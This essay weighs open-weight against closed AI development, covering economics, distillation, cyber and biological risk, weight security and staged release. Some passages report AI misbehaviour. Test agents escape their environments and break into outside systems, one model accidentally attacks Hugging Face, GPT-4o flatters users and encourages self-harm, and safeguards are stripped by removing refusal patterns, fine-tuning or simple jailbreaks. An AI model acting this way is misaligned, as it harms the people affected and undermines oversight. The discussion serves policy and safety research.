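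Other evidence suggests that customers had reasons to pay more for closed models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even large price differences had little effect on demand, and that customers kept using closed models for the work they considered most important. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that large companies were still paying Anthropic's premium prices after Kimi K3 came out. But some buyers do switch when the saving is big enough. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

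The claim that openness lowers prices for those who use it therefore seems well supported. There is much less evidence that it makes whole economies richer, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the question.

### How bond markets reacted to open and closed releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) takes a less direct approach, using long-term interest rates, which depend partly on what investors expect of the future. If investors expect great abundance, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. The same is true if they expect everyone to die. An earlier study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases, the opposite of what many people would have predicted. Nearly all of the models in that study were closed.

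Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. He estimated the average change in yields, relative to the general trend, on each trading day from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it, and added up the daily changes. When two releases came close together, the method divided the change in yields between them.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The difference of 27 to 30 basis points was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The evidence for the rise after open releases was weaker, and in some robustness tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the ordinary trend. Across all releases, the net effect was close to zero. How good a model was, how far it trailed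 the frontier and whether an open model came from China didn't explain the pattern.

It would be tempting to conclude that investors expect open AI to produce more growth. They might, but higher yields would also fit a greater fear of catastrophe. A more mundane possibility is that open models lead many ordinary firms to borrow and invest in AI, whereas the big closed labs and their backers can draw on money they already have. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations. He also warns that the sample is small and that the result depends on release dates being unrelated to other financial news. The study is a reason to think that investors care who can use a new model, but it can't show that they approve of openness. (Björkegren discloses that he advises Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.)

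### Outside scrutiny

The argument from scrutiny is that more people can find faults in a model when they don't need its developer's permission to examine it. Bostrom pointed out that openness also helps outsiders make an AI more capable, not just safer. If it speeds up both kinds of work equally, both advance sooner, but safety makes no progress relative to capability.

He gives two reasons why safety might gain more. One is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. A team that overestimates its model's programming ability will find out when the programs don't run, but if it overestimates the model's safety, it may not find out until something goes badly wrong. In the meantime, its members can talk one another into confidence, whereas outsiders don't share the team's assumptions or deadlines.

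The other reason is that openness lets in people whose motives differ from a company's. Safety benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so a company has less incentive to invest in it than in a better product. Academics and charities can't sell the product and may care more about the public good, so they could put a larger share of their effort into safety. Bostrom adds that this argument reverses for an exceptionally conscientious developer, because opening its work would let in people who care less than it does.

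Some safety research is also impossible through a paid service, because the researchers have to read or change a model's internal activity while it runs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give this as one of the main benefits of open weights. (Their framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.)

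In 2024, for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues used 13 open chat models to study how models refuse harmful requests. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern. Erasing the pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model to study why training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They also found an internal pattern behind the behaviour, and removing it also reduced the bad behaviour in versions of the model trained on different bad examples.

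Both projects needed access to weights, though not necessarily public weights, since OpenAI's staff did comparable work inside GPT-4o in 2025. But anyone can repeat an experiment on a Qwen model, while only OpenAI and those it lets in can repeat one on GPT-4o. Open weights also aid misuse, because Arditi's discovery gave people a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Some questions require more than weights. The study of how Olmo memorises information also needed the training data, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science and society need fully open-source models.

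The comparison with open-source software is weaker here than the July letter suggests. A programmer can find a faulty line of code by reading it and then correct it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A fix also helps only those who install the new version. Amodei rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted to settle the question case by case, through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to involve outsiders, but whether they need the weights depends on the research. Bostrom himself preferred to give outside safety researchers access without disclosing too much else.

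### Who pays for research whose results are free

One economic objection to open development is that if competitors can use a company's discoveries as soon as it makes them, the company may never earn back what it spent. The economist Joseph Schumpeter is the usual source for the idea that innovation requires some monopoly profit. In the charity's case above, the $1.75 that the seller charges on top of its running costs may have paid for the model.

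Bostrom thinks the answer depends on whether openness is a general rule or one developer's choice. A law or a strong professional norm would reduce the expected profits of every developer, and all of them might invest less. But he lists several incentives that would survive:

- A firm that does its own research keeps the skills it needs to understand and use other people's.
- Copying takes time and effort, so the inventor has a head start even if the idea is public.
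- An inventor who learns first that something is possible can trade on the knowledge.
- A new idea can raise the value of something else the inventor owns. A mining company with a better extraction method profits from its own ore even if its rivals copy the method.
- Openness helps a firm to hire good researchers, as it did around 2015.

A general rule of openness would also save money on patent disputes and duplicated research. Bostrom therefore could not say whether such a rule would speed up or slow down progress. He added that a slight slowdown might be worth accepting for cheaper and wider access, but that over a long period the harm from a large slowdown would probably outweigh the benefits of openness.

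The case for openness looks better when only one developer is more open than its commercial interest requires, because the others keep their usual incentives. Bostrom found a possible exception in a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul. Under some assumptions, a philanthropist who gives away innovations discourages so much commercial innovation that growth and welfare fall. For example, one free invention might lead private firms to abandon three others because they no longer expect to sell enough. Bostrom still thought that a philanthropic funder would probably speed progress by being open, at least if it shared theory or production methods rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones.

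This last condition matters more now than it did in 2017. Bostrom was writing about science and code, which rivals use to build their own systems. An open-weight model competes directly with the closed models that companies sell, so it falls outside the case he found reassuring.

So far there is little sign that free models have deterred investors. According to Taboga, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing and infrastructure by the time it filed to go public. Investment might have been even higher without competition from open models, but it has not collapsed in the way Schumpeter's argument might lead one to fear.

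Taboga thinks this is because open weights move profits around within the industry instead of eliminating them. Customers buy a service that includes computing capacity, tools, support and a contract, and publishing the weights gives away none of these. Much the same happened with software. Microsoft was once hostile to Linux but later made money running it for customers on its cloud. Many signatories of the July letter also stand to gain, since a cheaper model makes their chips, cloud services or applications more valuable. Companies that sell little besides access to a model are more exposed. In the days after K3's launch, shares in Zhipu, the company behind GLM, fell 35 percent, while those of the conglomerate Alibaba barely moved. Other news was moving markets that week, so K3 may not have caused all of it.

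In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure why companies open their models. They used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to estimate a two-stage economic model. In it, companies first decide how open to be, and other developers then choose which AI model to build on. Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness. They attribute the rest of the motive to companies learning from what others do with their models, which helps them improve the next one and attract more users.

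These estimates are preliminary, and the method assumes that companies know their own interests. Jamison and Yu set the costs so that their model reproduces the choices companies actually made, then attribute any part of those choices that immediate benefits cannot explain to long-term value. If Meta or Alibaba had misjudged the market, the method would count that mistake as long-term value too. Jamison and Yu also cite work by Habibi which suggests that the incentive to open a model may weaken as its quality nears the frontier, so companies could become less willing to share their most capable models.

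### Distillation and the next frontier model

Developers can also lose control of their results without publishing anything, because rivals can train on a closed model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

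In a podcast that Huxiu's *2万亿美元估值靠什么撑？* (2026) translated into Chinese, Nicholas Marwell and Sholto Douglas, two of Anthropic's technical staff, argue that distillation threatens investment. They say it can reproduce the current frontier but never advance it. Advancing it takes huge investment, and a single training run may one day cost $10 billion, $100 billion or even $1 trillion. A rival that can copy the result within a week or two for a fraction of that would be in a better position, they argue, because it has no research costs to recover.

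How serious this is depends mainly on the length of the lead. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $2 billion a month until somebody matches it, then nothing. A six-month lead yields a $2 billion profit, but a two-week lead recovers only $1 billion of the cost. Amodei's own estimate is closer to the first case, since he says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Marwell also expects the best models to become more valuable even as those slightly behind them become cheap commodities, which would make a short lead more profitable. Nagle and Yue's results suggest that many customers keep paying for a closed model after an equally good, cheaper open one appears, so they miss some of the savings from open models and help fund the next closed one.

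Taboga doubts that distillation works as well as people fear, though he calls the question open. A model that copies another learns from situations the original encountered, so it has no guidance when its own mistake leads to a different situation. If it departs from the original's path with probability *ε* at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. A copy might therefore do well on short benchmark questions and fail at long tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the copy never learns to recover from them, although its developer could train it further to do so.

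The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a normal way to improve and test models. Willison found this the only surprising part of the letter. They distinguish distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", for which they favour targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei says he wants the same. He and the signatories still disagree about how much copying is legitimate, and a ban on open weights would not settle that, because the copying starts from a closed service.

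## The case for closed development

The investment argument gives a developer reason to keep a model private until it has paid for itself. The safety argument would apply even if the developer had no need to recover its costs. A developer that runs its model as a service can watch for dangerous use, close the accounts of the people responsible and withdraw the model if it turns out to be unsafe, but it loses these abilities once it publishes the weights.

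Anthropic is the most prominent company to argue this way. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a public dispute between Anthropic's Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Huang, who wants more open American models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. Free alternatives put pressure on the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their closed models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, repeats a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei has said publicly that he does not want a ban.

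Some people who don't sell AI models also worry about open release. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. In a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models might soon be too risky to release openly, at least at first.

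### Why release is hard to undo

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If somebody had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have offered a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

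When people run a model on their own machines, its developer also cannot see what they do with it, or even tell how much misuse there is. The developer of a closed service, by contrast, can compare requests across accounts and notice that several of them belong to one criminal operation. Tse and colleagues add that nobody can make downloaded models label their output as AI-generated, which makes disinformation harder to trace.

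Downloaded models are also easier to alter. Anyone who runs one can train away its refusals and leave out the separate programs that screen requests and answers. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, because everyone else can download the altered copy.

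This matters more because developers cannot establish before release exactly what a model can do. Users keep finding ways to get more out of it, by training it further or connecting it to better tools. For example, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Yet 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed how much more training could improve it, though most people who download a model lack the staff and computing power Zhipu had for that training.

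Because release is permanent, it can make sense to wait even when releasing a model now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a model would bring 12 units of benefit but has a 10 percent chance of enabling a harm of 100. Releasing it now is worth 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 2 on average. Now suppose that six months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 10. The developer would then release the model only in the 90 percent of cases where it is safe, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If testing reveals nothing, the delay only loses 2 units of benefit. The argument therefore supports delaying release while there is something to learn, but gives much weaker support for keeping a model closed forever.

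Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put them back. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to use one, a few people would. People can't uninvent a technology, but a closed model is a partial exception because its owner can switch it off, which is no longer possible once the weights are published.

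Bostrom also wrote with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg about what they call the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its own safe to release, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The curse is a reason for each developer to give weight to what the others think. But it limits what one cautious company can achieve. Anthropic kept Claude closed, and this did not prevent Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3.

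### Marginal risk

A harmful use of an open model counts against openness only to the extent that the person could not have done the same thing without that model. Someone who gets a downloaded model to write a phishing email might otherwise have used ChatGPT, an older open model or an example from the web. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against any added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse, from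 phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had left out some of these steps. When they applied the test themselves, they thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but a good deal in the production of fake sexual images of real people.

The best open models at the time were from the Llama 2 generation and could do very little hacking on their own. The test is still useful, but its result for software flaws is out of date.

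OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. It trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, because it assumed somebody else would try. It compared these copies with its closed model o3, which did better, and with other open-weight models. In biology, gpt-oss appeared to add slightly to what open models could already do, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier.

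Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing open models can mislead if every developer does it in turn. If each release raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, each looks harmless next to the last, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. Comparing the model with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, avoids this problem, but the latest developer is then blamed for risk that earlier releases had already created.

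Comparisons with closed models have a different problem, because a closed model that refuses to help with an attack is not a real alternative for an attacker, however capable it is. The relevant comparison is with how much help the attacker could have got from the closed model in practice, which depends on its safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse than both at building exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Zhipu first gave the model only to selected security partners and held back the weights for about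 two weeks. These precautions are some evidence that the danger was more than a claim made by Zhipu's competitors, although a company may also want people to know that its model is powerful.

About a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April because it could build sophisticated exploits without human help. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release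 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so the high success rates mainly show that attackers do not need to. Simple techniques failed against Claude, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

Anthropic was assessing a competitor, but organisations with less at stake also found rapid progress. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had judged in July that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and clearly behind the best American models. In a later CAISI test, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, scoring 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit. By September, CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable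 open-weight model at cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model.

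Irregular also found that a model's memory of public code can inflate scores of this kind. In a separate test, the model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, and its memory of the code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change, but it would not have this advantage with a company's private software. Irregular had noticed the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

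GLM-5.3 perhaps added little to what expert attackers could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as the most advanced models without using those models. For less skilled attackers, the fair comparison is with older open models and whatever help a safeguarded closed model will give, and the tests suggest a substantial increase over that. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the focus on single skills is misplaced. He thinks most criminals are not held up by any one task, but could work very differently with a private assistant that helped with all of their tasks and refused nothing. If he is right, tests of exploit-building alone may understate the danger.

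Blanco relays Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks does count against the most alarming predictions. But investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used, and a private copy of a model leaves no records with its developer. A month is also a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have somebody discover it. The tests are better evidence of what attacks the model makes possible than of how often people will carry them out.

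### Biological weapons

A pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software patches. But the evidence that AI makes a pandemic more likely is less direct, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real biological weapon.

One approach is to test models' knowledge, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators published in 2025. Virologists wrote the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent, even though they had internet access and were given questions matched to their specialities.

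In 2025, Anthropic tried to measure more directly how much a model helps. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Those who could use only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model gave meaningful help, so it added stricter safeguards.

A good plan may still fail in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent several weeks on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI assistance completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people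 completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models tested were over a year old by late 2026.

Most of this research used closed models, so it is only indirect evidence about open-weight models. It suggests that an open model as knowledgeable as o3 could improve a novice's planning, but the evidence that it could make up for a lack of practical skill is much weaker. Tse and colleagues point out that running and altering the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. This is less reassuring for biological weapons than for petty fraud, because a group that can afford a laboratory may also be able to afford the computers.

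### Misuse and theft of closed models

People misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to attempted biological misuse.

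Advocates of open development can cite these cases as evidence that closed models are not safe, while advocates of closed development can reply that Anthropic found the attackers, cut off their access and shared what it had learned with the authorities. Neither side can use the cases to compare how often people misuse each kind of model, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects and nobody can write an equivalent report on GLM-5.3.

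Closed models can also do damage without a malicious user. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts how, in summer 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

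A closed model stays closed only as long as its developer can protect the file that holds its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the hardware. They defined five levels of security and thought that no company could yet reach the highest, which would withstand attacks by the most capable states. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that the new standard did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically targeted the company.

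One measure Anthropic adopted was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. This works because model weights are large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the system, a thief needs a hundred days to copy all the weights and is much more likely to be caught.

If the most capable governments can steal a model's weights anyway, keeping the weights closed may mostly keep them from everybody else. This is a serious objection to relying on secrecy against a rival state. The objection is weaker when the concern is criminals, who are less able to break into a well-guarded company, and a government that steals a model has good reasons not to post it online, where criminals could get it. But theft may be the worst outcome for someone who wants AI to serve the common good, because it gives the technology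 to an aggressive state without giving the public anything.

### The defenders' argument

People have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so defenders want the same models as attackers. A closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, because a request to look for weaknesses in a program reads much the same whoever sends it.

This happened to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. After one of OpenAI's models accidentally attacked its systems, closed models would not help the company respond, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when the writer's team asked for a security scan of its own software. Open weights also let defenders study sensitive systems without sending the details to another company. Zhipu released a scanning service, OpenVuln,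 alongside GLM-5.3.

Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview first, through its Project Glasswing. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI also let registered organisations use models with fewer restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such programmes can protect widely used software, which also benefits people who have never heard of them. But the company decides who qualifies, and smaller organisations may have to wait for approval or never get it.

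A head start for defenders is valuable because defence takes longer than attack. Suppose a model can be used to find a flaw in software that ten thousand hospitals use. The software's maker has to write a patch and every hospital has to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't. The attacker may well be faster if everyone gets the model on the same day, but if the maker gets it three months earlier, most hospitals could have the patch by the time the attacker starts looking. The advantage lasts only until an open model is equally capable, so the head start helps only if people install patches before then.

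The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason not to keep such models from defenders permanently, but a weaker reason to release them to everyone at once. It is strongest for models that are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as GLM-5.3 was in Zhipu's own tests. Saxe, who takes the threat from open models very seriously, still doesn't think denying people access is enough.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

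The most promising technical reply to the case for closed development is to keep dangerous material out of an open model's training data. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it not to share that knowledge. If the model was never trained on the material, removing its refusals doesn't reveal much.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They searched for documents that contained suspicious terms, then had another model judge which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

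The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering doesn't stop a model from helping someone who already has the relevant documents.

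The models in that experiment were small, and later results are mixed. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025, reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by 33 percent relative to chance, with little effect on its other abilities. Casper and colleagues report that a version of filtering OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss did not work. Filtering, they say, seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues cannot say exactly why some attempts succeed and others fail, partly because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

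Filtering also has drawbacks. The method in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents, and a model trained without information about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, because they can learn from fewer examples or infer a missing fact from related ones.

These are among the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues describe. Others include training models to resist tampering and testing them with the changes a malicious user might make, as well as in the form the developer releases. Researchers also lack good ways to trace where copies and modified versions end up. Casper and colleagues do not expect any safeguard to be perfect, since enough further training on enough data can undo it. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards so expensive and difficult that few people can do it.

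Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter out of training data, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge and a model that could not understand software flaws would be a poor programmer. GLM-5.3 also improved by practising on cyber tasks, and filtering would not stop a developer from training a model on such tasks.

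## The case for opening some things and closing others

The risk of misuse gives developers a reason to withhold the weights of a very capable model. It gives them much less reason to hide a technique for catching a model's mistakes, or their plans for what to do if they build superintelligence. Developers can publish some of these and keep others private, so they have to work out which are safe to share, and when.

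In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early attempt to sort what should be open from what should be closed. She worried that complete secrecy would let one organisation choose an AGI's values for everybody, and that complete openness would give a working AGI to anyone with enough computing power. She separated strategic information, such as a project's goals, forecasts and the membership of its ethics board, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a written description.

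Krakovna also suggested that a developer could publish the objective function, which defines what the system tries to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the system's aims without learning how to build it. This would be harder with today's language models, because they learn much of their behaviour from examples and human ratings, and no short piece of code defines their aims. The nearest equivalents are the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they want their models to act, but these can't show whether the training worked.

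### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Krakovna was responding partly to an early version of Bostrom's 2017 paper. Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable if one considers only the near term. He judges some kinds of openness differently from others when he considers the arrival of superintelligence.

| What a developer could be open about | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
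| Safety methods and risks | Share | Outsiders can contribute work and an independent view |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally share | Projects with widely liked goals gain support, and rivals trust each other more |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but developers may race harder |
| Science and source code | Share early, but risky near the final stage | Early results would spread anyway, while late ones could cost a leader the time it needs for safety work |
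| Data | Much like science and code | Many datasets help with only one application, and some contain private information |

He approves of sharing safety methods only if they don't reveal too much about anything else. His argument about goals also depends on whether rivals believe what a developer publishes. Rivals may reasonably ignore an admirable mission statement because any company can write one.

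Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public to plan, and makes it easier for a government to see when it would have to take control of the leading project. Bostrom notes that people disagree about who should get this information. Some would tell mainly scientific and political elites, because they think wide public debate in Europe held up genetically modified food, which they consider a useful technology. Others think the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, executives and officials. Bostrom doesn't choose between them, but he points out that planning requires knowing what AI can do and what its developers intend, not knowing the code.

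### The dilemma of starting open and closing later

If AI that might escape human control is still far off, anything a lab could publish today will probably have spread by the time it matters, even if the lab keeps it secret. The lab could therefore publish freely now and stop when the final stage of development begins, because it may then need a lead over its rivals to pause for safety work.

One of the main reasons to want openness was to prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself, but a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has promised nothing about the final stage, when the promise would matter most. If the lab instead commits irrevocably to publishing, outsiders can rely on it, and other developers who expect to share in its success have less reason to hurry. But the lab must then publish its most powerful discoveries at the most dangerous time,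 even if it has just found a serious fault in its safety methods.

OpenAI's gradual retreat from openness shows that a policy of openness is a weak promise if the developer can reverse it. Each release of open weights is permanent, but the developer can stop releasing new ones. It therefore loses control of the models it has already published, while the public has no assurance that later, more powerful systems will be open too.

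In a footnote, Bostrom adds that moving from closed to open may be easier than moving the other way. If so, starting closed preserves a valuable option, because the lab can still publish later. He still thinks that people who oppose openness in the late stages could favour it in the early ones, when its downsides are smaller. That advice is hard to apply without a way to recognise the final stage, which he doesn't offer. If the companies that say they are close to AGI are right, the argument for publishing the newest science is weaker than it was in 2017.

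### Releasing weights in stages

Current proposals for partial openness mostly concern model weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Evaluators would test the model against specific threats, such as an attempt to make a chemical weapon. The results could be presented in a safety case, in which a developer makes exact claims about a system's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. The UK's AI Security Institute uses this method. Government safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds, with help from specialists in fields like biosecurity, and developers would apply the thresholds.

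Most models would remain open under this scheme. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as researchers must apply to use UK Biobank's medical records. Others might run experiments on it in a sandbox without getting the weights. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

Özcan and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and they acknowledge that developers' safety frameworks are voluntary and that outsiders can't verify whether companies follow them. Specialists may also disagree about where a threshold belongs. In 2025 the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND studied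 general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance.

Tse and colleagues give developers a more detailed procedure. A developer first trains its own model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compares the result with existing tools and models. It also considers who might use the model, in what settings, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model, but it restricts or stages the release of a yellow one and withholds a red one until it has reassessed the model.

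The thresholds come from an overall judgement rather than a formula, but Tse and colleagues say that they should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones. They want developers to repeat the tests after any important change to the training, the tools or the form of release, and they recommend third-party audits for models that exceed the closed frontier. The release decision still rests mainly with the developer, and developers could reach different conclusions about the same model. Moving a model into the red zone after its release also comes too late.

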